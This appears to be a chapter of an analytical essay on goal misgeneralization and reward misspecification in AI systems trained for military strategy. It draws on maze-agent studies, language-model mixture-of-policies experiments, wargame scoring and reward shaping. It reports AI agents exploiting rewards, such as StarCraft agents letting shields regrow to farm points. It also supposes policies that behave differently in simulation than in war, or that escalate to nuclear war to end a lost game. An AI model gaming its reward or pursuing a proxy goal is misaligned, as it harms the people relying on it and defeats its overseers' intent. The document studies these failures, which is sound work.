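Each of these demonstrations used one or two changes that the researchers chose by hand. In May 2026, Brown and Young asked whether an agent's training history could predict what it would pursue across hundreds of new situations. Their study of 108 maze agents, which the previous section cited as evidence that learned behaviour is orderly, also gives the most detailed picture so far of where learned goals come from.

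Every agent started with random weights and trained on new 8-by-8 mazes, which it saw as images. Agents earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The objects were the 12 combinations of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one object each for three million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents.

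The tests included a colour, green, and two shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, that no agent had trained on. This brought the total to 24 objects, which form the 276 test pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and a game ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object. Before the tests, none of the 108 agents had seen two objects in one maze.

To turn the results into preferences, Brown and Young scored the objects with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The probability that an agent picks object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores, V_A and V_B:

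P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If object A scores 200 points higher than object B, the agent picks A about 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points higher than C, the agent should pick A over C about 91% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young also entered "neither object" as a competitor and fixed its score at zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends to leave the object alone. Most objects had negative scores for most agents.

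The scores predicted 89.73% of the preferences that Brown and Young held back for testing, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 89.73% excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points. It is also an average over nearly 300 agents, some of which Brown and Young trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

A network that did no planning and simply steered towards whatever looked most like its training object would also produce scores consistent in this way.

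Brown and Young also averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or shape to compare how strongly each feature attracted the agents. Shapes generally mattered more than colours. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest among the features used in training. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The reward was identical in both cases, so the difference came from how easily the network picked up each shape.

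Langosco and colleagues' agent went by colour rather than shape when it chose the yellow gem, so shape does not always dominate. Both teams used networks designed for images, but the objects and the networks' designs differed. Researchers probably have to measure which feature dominates in each kind of system, so it would be hard to predict an AI strategist's proxy goal from first principles.

Training could affect the value of features that never appeared in it. In the model that Brown and Young fitted to their data, training on diamonds also raised the value of circles. The drawings were only 16 pixels across, so the network may have had trouble telling some shapes apart.

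### Goals that persist from earlier training

Brown and Young found that an agent trained on one goal and then another often keeps preferences from the first. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to go for crosses, but it also kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Two-stage agents generally showed this pattern, whether or not their two goals had a feature in common. A final round of good training may therefore not be enough to correct a bad goal.

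When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training also interfered with learning in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The training records suggest that an agent already heading for anything red collects the reward for red crosses from the start, so training does little to teach it about crosses. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents showed no drop because the new object had a feature they already pursued.

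Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking." A dog that already expects food when a bell rings learns little about a light that comes on with the bell.

Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. In a simplified version, an agent values an object at the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises both values until the sum reaches a target, say 100, and then stops. If the agent already values the object at v, each of the two features gains:

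increase = (100 − v) / 2

The values below come from this simplified arithmetic, in which all features start at zero. In the full model, features get unequal shares, depending on how strongly each one pulls.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 75 | 25 | 50 |

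In the third row, a red cross is worth 50 at the start of the second stage because the agent already values red. Training adds the missing 50 points, 25 each to red and cross. Diamond keeps its 50 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. The agent then values a red diamond at 125 and a red cross at 100, so it would choose the red diamond even though its most recent training rewarded only red crosses. The last two rows differ only in the order of training. With a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features would end at 50 in either order. This matches the experiments, where order made a large difference only when the two goals shared a feature.

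The full model has 57 parameters, shared across all agents, and correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in about 88% of pairs that were not near-ties. Accuracy fell to 77% when Brown and Young used only the last stage of training, but was still 87% when they used both stages and ignored their order. Overall, the content of an agent's training therefore mattered far more than its order. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages much better than random guessing.

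Developers could plausibly also train an AI strategist in stages, starting with single battles and a reward for enemy losses, then moving on to whole campaigns and a reward for achieving the war aim. If the maze results carried over, the worst case would be a set of campaigns in which destroying the enemy usually achieved the war aim. The strategist would score highly from the start of the second stage, so training would do little to teach it anything else. The developers would see the smooth transition as a good sign, but it could mean that the strategist was still pursuing enemy losses.

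This finding may not extend to other settings, because Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent, in one kind of maze. They also mention recent research suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of both easy features and earlier goals.

### Language models with a built-in failure

Large language models can misgeneralize without reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of simple sums, each with two unknowns. The model had to ask for their values before it answered. When a new sum had one or three unknowns, Gopher asked the right number of questions. When a sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, Gopher still asked what 6 was before giving the correct answer. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what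 you need" and "always ask something first".

In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues published *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, which describes an experiment that makes such an ambiguity explicit. They started from the idea that a language model may contain several ways of behaving, and that reinforcement learning may change how often each one appears without changing the behaviours themselves.

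To test it, they built a model with exactly two policies. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions, each with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character starts its answer with its name, which shows which policy is active. After training on 1,500 example transcripts, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

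Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. They rewarded correct answers but not the use of either name. The model's accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65. Under label B it fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions under the two labels were the same, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. It now answered almost every question as Alice, who refuses under label B. When they trained the mixture on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

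They repeated the experiment on three other models, with the following average accuracies over five runs.

| Model | Label used in training | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |

The largest model learned the rewarded task best and failed just as completely on the other label. Its greater capability gave no protection.

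A sceptic might suspect that the artificial labels, the names or the easy option of refusing explain the result, so Barzdukas and colleagues changed each in turn:

- They removed the labels and used two different question sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension. Training on reading raised accuracy there from 17% to 34% and cut accuracy on science from 37% to zero.
- They replaced the names with languages. One policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and training on label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under label A from 40% to 95%. Correct answers under label A fell from 55% to 11%.
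- They replaced refusals with systematic wrong answers, in which the model gives the letter after the correct one. Accuracy under the untrained label fell from 0.40 to 0.15.

The wrong-answer version comes closest to goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. A refusal could look like mere inactivity, but a model that reliably picks the letter after the correct answer has to work out the correct answer first.

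### How training selects a policy

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a result about the selection itself. Suppose a model mixes several fixed policies, and policy i has a share wᵢ of the mixture and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. An adjustable number ηᵢ determines each share, with a higher ηᵢ giving a larger one:

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σ exp(ηⱼ), summed over all policies j

If training follows the gradient of the average reward, R, each ηᵢ changes at the rate:

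rate of change of ηᵢ = wᵢ (rᵢ − R)

A policy's share grows if it earns more reward than the average and shrinks if it earns less. If training continues indefinitely, the share of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. The formula has no term for behaviour outside training.

Applied to the invented example in the previous section, this result means that with 1% distinguishing scenarios, the force-destroying policy's two-point lead would eventually let it take over the whole mixture, even from a small initial share.

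The proof also covers ties, which matter just as much here because a proxy goal and a war aim may earn the same reward in training. Among policies tied for the highest reward, one that starts with a larger share extends its lead. Suppose a policy that destroys enemy forces has 60% of the mixture, one that pursues the war aim has 30%, and a blundering policy has 10%. The first two earn 0.9 and the third earns nothing, so the average is 0.81. The rate for the force-destroying policy is 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054, and for the war-aim policy it is 0.027. Both gain at the blunderer's expense, but the gap between them widens even though they earn the same reward. It is still an open question whether the runner-up's share eventually disappears.

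The proof assumes that the policies stay fixed and only their shares change. Ordinary training changes both, so the result is a guide to only one of the pressures on a model.

Training on a wider range of tasks did not necessarily help. In a larger version of the experiment, each question carried one of six labels, and the model contained 20 policies that each answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on labels A, D and F. The only policy that answered under all three became dominant. Accuracy under those labels rose to about 60%, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero.

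Another version imitated regular retraining on recent data. Questions were labeled with years from 2024 to 2027. Each of three policies answered questions up to a different year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused all later ones. The model mostly followed the 2024 policy at first. After training on 2025 questions, it followed the 2025 policy in 81% of answers, and after further training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy in 96%. Each round corrected the model's behavior for the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. An army that retrained its AI strategist after every exercise could see the same steady improvement without any gain in the next war.

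However, none of the three policies answered questions for 2027, so selection could not have produced one that did. The whole study is limited in the same way, because Barzdukas and colleagues put the failure into the model by hand and then showed that ordinary training on a correct reward would bring it out. They call their models existence proofs. The experiment shows that a model can score higher in training while failing completely elsewhere, but it does not estimate how often a model would acquire such a policy on its own.

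### What carries over to an AI strategist

The rates in these experiments, such as 89% or 100%, don't measure how often a deployed system would go wrong, because researchers usually chose each test because it separated two goals. The maze networks were also tiny by current standards; Brown and Young's had 4.8 million parameters. Their goals were visible objects, whereas a war aim has no shape or colour, and an AI strategist might receive tables, maps and text instead of a picture.

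These differences could make misgeneralization more or less likely. If networks favour simple features in campaigns as they do in mazes, they would be more likely to learn a proxy such as sinking ships. But a language model has been trained on text about truces, blockades and exhausted governments, while Brown and Young's agents had no comparable information about what their designers might want. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

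The selection mechanism is more likely to carry over to wargame training, because it depends on how reward changes a policy, not on mazes or quiz questions. When the war aim and a proxy earn the same score, other factors determine which one the policy learns, such as which features the network learns easily, what it learned in an earlier stage, or which behaviour was more common at the start. These factors all had measurable effects in the experiments or follow from the proof, and a simulated campaign would not remove any of them.

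A model also needs some cue to behave differently in war, and the experiments supplied an obvious label. Real systems may find their own cues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. A combat simulator, with its fixed map formats and tidy reports, would probably be easy to tell from a war. A model could therefore learn a policy specific to simulation, though this is not evidence that training would produce one.

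Further learning during the war might correct a wrong goal, but *Goal Misgeneralization* includes a case where the correction comes too late. An agent that kept learning as it acted was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave enough standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and had nothing left to learn from.

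## Winning the scenario instead of securing the war aim

A simulated campaign has to end, and the software has to record who won. Developers typically build in two opposing sides, a condition that ends the game (such as the fall of a capital), a last turn in case neither side meets that condition, and a result of win, loss or draw. Real wars lack these features. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz observed that a defeated state often regards its defeat as a passing evil that later politics may put right. In *Every War Must End* (1971), the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that governments plan their opening campaigns in detail but give little thought to how the fighting will end. An AI strategist trained only on campaigns that stop at victory would get no practice in ending a war.

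### What counted as victory in 24 simulated invasions

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Cancian and colleagues ran it 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. People made the decisions for both sides, and fixed rules determined the results of combat. Success meant that Taiwan remained an autonomous political entity. Cancian and colleagues did not count American losses or damage to Taiwan's economy in this test, because official American and Taiwanese policy states the goal without discussing the harm involved in achieving it. They graded each game on a five-step scale, from Chinese victory through three kinds of stalemate to Chinese defeat.

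In three of the games, Cancian and colleagues used the assumptions they thought most likely. Two ended in clear Chinese defeats and one in a stalemate that was going against China. The United States lost between 168 and 372 combat aircraft in these games, and each time it also lost two aircraft carriers and between 7 and 20 other large warships. Taiwan's army was damaged but unbroken, and the island had no electricity or basic services. Across all the scenarios, American aircraft losses averaged 200 to 500, which would take two to four years to replace at current rates of purchase. Replacing the ships would take decades. Cancian and colleagues warn that the United States could win and still suffer more in the long run than the "defeated" Chinese.

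The report gives readers the losses along with the grade, and its closing chapter is mostly about the losses. A policy trained with the grade as its reward would get only the grade.

The games are also graded before the war is over. Most lasted about six turns, or three weeks of fighting, although Cancian and colleagues expect that a full campaign would take months. They say that even after a clear Chinese defeat, the main challenge for the United States would be finding an acceptable way to end hostilities. They quote the historian Cathal Nolan, who thinks the hardest thing in war is turning success in combat into a political result that the other side accepts. A policy trained on these games would receive its full reward before it had to attempt this.

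### The last turn

A fixed end affects what a policy learns by changing the update target. In Black and Darken's system, the target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the second term is the value of the future. The last turn has no next action, so the usual practice is to drop that term and leave only the immediate reward, r. Anything a side still has at that point, such as unfired missiles, rested troops or an ally's goodwill, is worth nothing unless the scoring rule counts it separately.

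Suppose a brigade can seize a town worth 10 points on the last turn, but the enemy will destroy the brigade the following day. The brigade would otherwise have been worth 40 points over the rest of the war. The attack scores +10 in the simulator but loses a net 30 points in a war that continues. This is a familiar habit among board wargame players, who throw exhausted units at an objective on the last turn because nothing that happens to those units afterwards can change the result. Black and Darken added their final bonus to discourage this habit.

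Because the managers could see the phase of the game, a policy could confine its recklessness to the end. An army that used the policy in a war would have to decide what phase number to give it. If developers removed the phase counter but kept the 40-phase limit, the policy could not tell which turn was the last, and it might undervalue its reserves a little on every turn.

In May 1940, Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, urged his government not to send more fighter squadrons to France, because Britain would need them for its own defence if France fell. In a simulator that stopped when the battle for France was decided, every squadron he kept at home would have been wasted. A similar question arises in the Taiwan games, where the American players fired the entire US stock of about 450 long-range anti-ship missiles within a week in each of the three most likely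 cases. This may well have been right, since sinking the invasion fleet quickly usually decided the outcome, but a three-week game can't show whether the United States would have needed those missiles in the fourth month.

Cancian and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a rule that held back sizeable forces on both sides for possible fighting in the South China Sea. A policy trained under such a rule would never have to decide how much to keep in reserve.

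Developers can reduce the effect by keeping the second term of the update when a game stops at the time limit rather than because the war has ended. The network then has to estimate the value of the final position from similar positions earlier in other games, so it still learns nothing about events that happen only after the limit. Longer campaigns would help, but discounting also reduces the value of distant results. If each decision covered a week, Black and Darken's discount of 0.93 would reduce the value of a result a year away to about 2%.

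### Costly wins and cheap ones

If a win earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a policy's average reward is simply its probability of winning. Imagine that one plan wins 90% of the time and loses five ships, while another wins 91% of the time and loses 40. The second plan scores higher. To reverse the ranking, developers could subtract a penalty λ for each ship:

0.90 − 5λ > 0.91 − 40λ, which holds if λ > 0.01/35

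The first plan is therefore better if a victory is worth fewer than 3,500 ships, as almost any government would agree it is. But a score that counts only wins sets λ to zero, which makes losing any number of ships acceptable for one more percentage point of win probability.

In 1943, Allied commanders decided to isolate Rabaul, the main Japanese base in the South-West Pacific, instead of storming it. An assault might have contributed just as surely to winning the war. The case for bypassing the base rested largely on saving lives and time, which a score based only on winning does not count.

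Choosing λ is a political judgement. Cancian and colleagues take no position on whether the benefits of defending Taiwan would outweigh the costs, and they doubt that the public's tolerance for losses is predictable. Sudden heavy losses might produce determination, as after Pearl Harbor, or withdrawal, as after the 1983 bombing of the American barracks in Beirut. A single number per ship would hide that uncertainty, but it would still be better than zero.

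People are also less likely to notice the problem when a wargame reports only the result. The foreword to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* complains that many senior leaders want computer wargames to act as an oracle that quickly passes or fails a plan. It argues that a game loses its value if people don't understand how events led to the verdict. A staff that received only "pass" for the two plans above would have no reason to ask about the other 35 ships.

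### No gain in a settlement

Scoring two sides by win, loss or draw makes the game zero-sum, which war rarely is. Suppose two governments each value outright victory at 100, a compromise at 60 and defeat at 0, and fighting on would subtract 40 from each side's outcome. If they are evenly matched, fighting on is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 to each, so both should take the compromise. If the simulator scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, a policy with a 51% chance of winning scores higher on average by fighting on than by accepting a draw.

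Self-play can strengthen the habit. In a zero-sum game, a competent opponent offers a truce only when it expects to do worse without one, so the offer is evidence that the other side would gain by refusing. A policy could learn to treat every proposal as a sign of weakness and keep attacking. That would be sound play in the simulator, but in the strait example it would lose the agreement that reopened the strait.

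The Korean armistice of July 1953 left the peninsula divided close to where the war had begun. The simulator's scoring would count this as a draw, worth no more to either side than an even chance of total victory or total defeat. It would not count the deaths that another year of fighting would have caused. This is only an analogy, since no AI system has faced such a choice.

Training scenarios may also start too late in a crisis for a policy to learn about settlements. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* criticises scenarios that start with China already committed to war and its forces fully mobilised, because this steers the players' choices. A policy trained only on such scenarios would have no examples of a crisis ending without fighting, so it could not learn what deterrence or a concession might achieve.

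Some wargames do cover the end of a war. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that drew on its participants' experience of playing such a game. The participants discussed which choices by the United States and its allies would discourage escalation and set the conditions for a durable peace, and how the risk of an opportunistic attack in a second theatre would affect those choices. Answers to these questions would be hard to score as a win, loss or draw between two sides.

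### Starting again after ruin

A British Ministry of Defence manual, which CSIS quotes, describes wargames as "safe-to-fail" environments. People use them for this reason, since an officer can learn from losing a simulated army without real harm. When a policy is trained in a wargame, the software records the result and sets up the next campaign. If a destroyed country and a lost province both count as defeats, the policy receives the same penalty for each.

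Suppose that a policy is losing. A cautious defence would give it a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of ordinary defeat. A gamble would give it a 15% chance of winning, a 45% chance of ordinary defeat and a 40% chance of nuclear war. A win scores +1 and an ordinary defeat −1. The better choice then depends on how developers score a nuclear war:

| Score for nuclear war | Cautious defence | Gamble |
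|---|---|---|
| −1, the same as defeat | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| 0, because the game stops without a result | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| −10, ten times worse than defeat | −0.80 | −4.30 |

The middle row is the most dangerous because starting a nuclear war on purpose would earn 0, which is more than either plan earns. An ordinary design could produce this row. Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* says that many current simulations either stop as soon as nuclear hostilities begin or have controllers who step in to prevent escalation. If developers trained a policy on such a simulation and forgot to score the interruption, the policy could learn to start a nuclear war to end a game it was losing. If the controllers always stepped in, it could learn to treat escalation as harmless.

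In October 1962, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba instead of bombing the Soviet missile sites there. Bombing might have removed the missiles sooner, but it carried a greater risk of nuclear war. If failure to remove the missiles and a nuclear war had both counted simply as losses, only the overall chance of success would have mattered.

Human players have their own sense of what would be ruinous. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, finds that researchers there rarely discussed ethics, but that moral judgements emerged as they played the Cold War Game by hand in the mid-1950s. A policy trained from scratch on scores lacks this source of restraint. A language model may have learned some restraint from its training text, but further training on a score that ignores ruin could weaken it.

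### Ranking players by their best games

The Marine Corps University tournament against an AI opponent shows how a scoring rule can reward gambling even when each game is scored sensibly. MeriTalk reports that players must complete at least five games in each of the two scenarios and may play more if software licences are available. The organisers average each player's five highest scores in each scenario and combine the two averages, so bad games beyond the best five don't lower the final score.

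Consider a steady player who scores 70 in every game and a gambler who scores 100 in 30% of games and 40 in the rest. The gambler's average is 58, so the steady player is the better choice for a battle that will happen once. Their expected tournament scores in one scenario are:

| Games played | Steady player | Gambler |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 58 |
| 9 | 70 | 72 |
| 20 | 70 | 95 |

The rule suits a tournament whose purposes include learning, since it frees players to experiment. It ranks the human players, and MeriTalk does not suggest that anyone will train the AI opponent on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning averages over all games, so it would favour steady players. But if developers kept only the highest-scoring simulated campaigns and trained a language model to imitate them, they would favour gamblers for the same reason the tournament does.

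Fight Club International ran a wargaming tournament in which only half of the 200 points available in each game were for the result on the final screen. Members who weren't playing awarded up to 50 points for the plan and up to 50 for the review afterwards. Both teams lost points if they failed to finish by the deadline, so they shared a small interest in finishing on time. Judging the plan separately makes a lucky win worth less than a well-planned one, although a policy trained on these scores might learn to write plans that please the judges.

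### A wrong victory condition, or a right one learned too narrowly

Most of the habits described so far would come from a wrong victory condition in training. A policy that spends its last reserves on the final turn, or accepts 35 extra losses for one percentage point, is doing what the developers chose to reward. The score is misspecified, and the developers can correct it by changing the formula or running the campaign for longer.

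A correct victory condition can still produce a policy with a narrower goal than the one being scored. Suppose developers trained a policy on the Taiwan invasion games and scored it on everything the government cared about, including losses and Taiwan's autonomy years later. Cancian and colleagues found that the critical factor in these games was whether China held working ports and airfields on the island. The policy might therefore learn to keep Chinese forces out of the ports, because doing so would earn nearly the same score as protecting autonomy.

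A blockade would show whether a policy had learned to guard ports or to secure the war aim. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025) reports on 26 games in which China tries to cut Taiwan off, and concludes that China could inflict serious hardship. A policy that had learned to guard ports might defend them expertly while Taiwan ran out of fuel. This would be goal misgeneralization, because the policy would score badly on its original, correct reward. The invasion games also assume that Taiwan resists. If its government surrendered with every port intact, a policy with this narrow goal would fail in the same way.

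A policy might leave nothing for day 22 for either of two reasons. If the score stops counting on day 21, the policy is following a bad score. If the score covers the whole war but every training war happened to end by day 21, the score was right and the policy learned a habit that fitted only short wars. In the second case, developers would have to add longer wars to the training.

### Stating the aim as an instruction

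Leaders might avoid this problem by telling an AI strategist what they want, including when to stop. RAND tried a version of this in the 1980s. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes simulated American and Soviet leaderships called "Sams" and "Ivans". An analyst first wrote a short essay on a leadership's world view, strategy, values and temperament, then turned it into many if-then rules that covered when to escalate and when to end the war. Davis and colleagues illustrate the intended reasoning with an imaginary leader who has achieved his main objectives, sees little more to gain and large risks in continuing, and decides to wind the war down.

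The Sam and Ivan models had no victory score pushing them to finish off the enemy, but their rules were hard to write. Davis and colleagues admit that nobody could supply proven rules, because there had been few superpower crises and no superpower war. They wanted analysts with little programming experience to be able to read and change the rules. But according to Air University's summary of a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, the rules became too opaque for government users and military staff to interpret or control. The users eventually abandoned the models as practical decision tools.

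A modern developer would more likely train one policy on many written aims and hope it would follow a new one. The closest evidence comes from robots. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models can succeed at more than 90% of familiar tasks and cope well with rewording. But when told to put a plate on a cabinet, one of them sometimes grasped a bowl cleanly and put it there instead, because its training demonstrations had used a bowl.

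Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials in which they changed the instruction or the scene. The robot repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, did roughly what the changed task required in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. A second model did worse, repeating a familiar behaviour in 73% and doing roughly what was required in 14%. The robots were still responding to the scene. When the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, the robot reached accurately for the object in the familiar place, although the instruction named the other one.

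In these demonstrations, each instruction was paired with a narrow set of movements. A robot could therefore succeed either by working out what the instruction required in the scene or by recognising the instruction and repeating the movements paired with it. Neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor training on several instructions in one scene removed the problem. In one group of ten tasks that shared a scene, only the instruction showed which task to do, yet the robot often responded to new instructions by performing one of the other familiar tasks.

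Performance improved with training in which the same instruction required different actions in different scenes. Success after objects had swapped places rose from 36% to 59% in simulation. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. In an early attempt, success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% because the two versions of each scene looked too similar for the robot to tell which movement was right.

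For the strait, this would mean training on "reopen the strait" with an enemy who fights to the last ship, one who would withdraw under an agreement, and one who has already mined the channel. The AI strategist would also need information that distinguishes these cases, which is much harder to get in war than on a tabletop because intelligence reports may not reveal whether an enemy would honour an agreement. The robots learned by imitating demonstrations, not from a score, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a campaign planner. Language models contain far more information about the meaning of a war aim, but the robot models are also trained to use language, and that did not prevent the failure.

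A broad aim also leaves the strategist to choose its own intermediate targets, such as a port to capture. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that planners that propose their own targets make fewer mistakes, both of competence and of goal, when they can better judge which targets are achievable. That judgment would help the strategist reject a port the army could not take, but it would not rule out an easily captured port that had no bearing on whether the strait reopened.

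Leaders may also leave out something important when they state a war aim. "Keep Taiwan autonomous" accurately describes the policy that Cancian and colleagues used, but it sets no limit on losses, so an AI strategist that followed it perfectly could recommend a victory whose losses the government would regret.

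## Destroying enemy forces instead of securing the war aim

Relieving a besieged city may require destroying an army, so enemy losses are a natural thing to reward in training. They are also easy to count, and they start on the first day of a campaign. But a trained policy can sometimes inflict more losses by serving the war aim badly.

### Why developers reward enemy losses

The most faithful score would count only the final result. *StarCraft II* (2017), a paper that set up the strategy game as a test for learning agents, describes a win, tie or loss as "the real reward that we care about". It also offers the game's running score, which rises when a player gathers resources and falls when the player loses units or buildings. This score gives an agent much more frequent feedback but correlates only to some extent with winning.

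An untrained policy hardly ever earns the real reward. If winning a campaign takes 20 good decisions in a row, and a policy choosing at random gets each one right half the time, it will win about one campaign in a million. All the other campaigns get the same score, so they provide no basis for favouring one action over another. Even when the policy wins, a single score at the end of a long campaign doesn't show which decisions led to the win.

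Developers therefore add points for intermediate achievements, a practice called reward shaping. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up 14 small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit and sees only that unit's surroundings. The stated goal is to win as many battles as possible, but by default the agents earn points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for victory. The paper also provides a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from wins and losses alone "prohibitively hard" in most of the battles. The agents in the 2021 paper mastered 13 of the 14 battles with the help of the extra points.

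The extra points can also lead an agent away from the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives an example from the dungeon game NetHack. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they learn nothing if it is the only thing rewarded. Developers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper.

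### Extra points that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra points are safe. Developers first choose a "potential" Φ, a number for every possible state of the game. When the game moves from state s to state s′, the policy receives its normal reward plus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount on future rewards. Adding F never changes which policy is best.

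Suppose Φ is the amount of enemy strength destroyed and not replaced, and γ is 1. Destroying a company of 100 soldiers earns the policy 100 points, which it loses if the enemy replaces the company. The policy can't accumulate points by repeating this cycle, because returning to any earlier position cancels the points gained since leaving it.

Over a campaign of T moves, the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra points add up, after discounting, to:

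total = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If developers set the potential of every final state to zero, this total is the same for all policies that start from the same position. In the example, they would have to take back all the points for enemy losses when the campaign ended. The points would still guide the policy during the campaign, but they would not make a victory with more enemy losses score higher than one with fewer.

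A presentation of the proof by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains the result through the value of each action. If Q(s, a) is the best total reward a policy can expect after taking action a in state s, the extra points change it to:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in a given state falls by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The values of any policy fall by that amount too, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Klassen adds that learning would be easy if the potential matched the true value of each position. Developers who knew those values for a war would have little need to train an AI strategist, but a rough estimate can still help.

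Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designers can assume more about the environment. Klassen cites an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Corbett's squad, which earned points for approaching the enemy, may have had a similar incentive. If Corbett had used a potential based on distance, the squad would have lost those points whenever it moved away again.

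### StarCraft agents that let the enemy recover

Some StarCraft units have shields that take damage before their health does, and the shields slowly regenerate. Samvelyan and colleagues' default reward counted damage to shields as well as health, but subtracted nothing when the shields regenerated. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this by letting an enemy unit recover its shields and then damaging them again, instead of killing the unit when they had the chance.

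Suppose an enemy unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, each point of damage earns one point of reward, and killing the unit earns a bonus of 10. An agent earns 160 points by killing the unit immediately, but 610 by stripping its shields ten times, waiting for them to regrow after each of the first nine, and then killing it. With a potential based on the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agent would lose 50 points each time the shields regrew, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

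*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes the same behavior in the one battle its agents failed to master. They controlled three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger up close. The sensible tactic is to shoot, retreat when the Zealots come near, and shoot again. After brief training, the agents won almost every time, but then their win rate fell and became unstable while their average reward rose quickly. The paper attributes this to agents keeping the enemy alive to collect more points. The benchmark counts a timeout as a defeat, so an agent that delays the final kill too long would lose a battle it could have won.

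The score was misspecified, since the agents kept improving on the reward they received. The problem was visible in the win rate but not in the reward. When the developers later closed this loophole, agents found a way to exploit the simulator itself.

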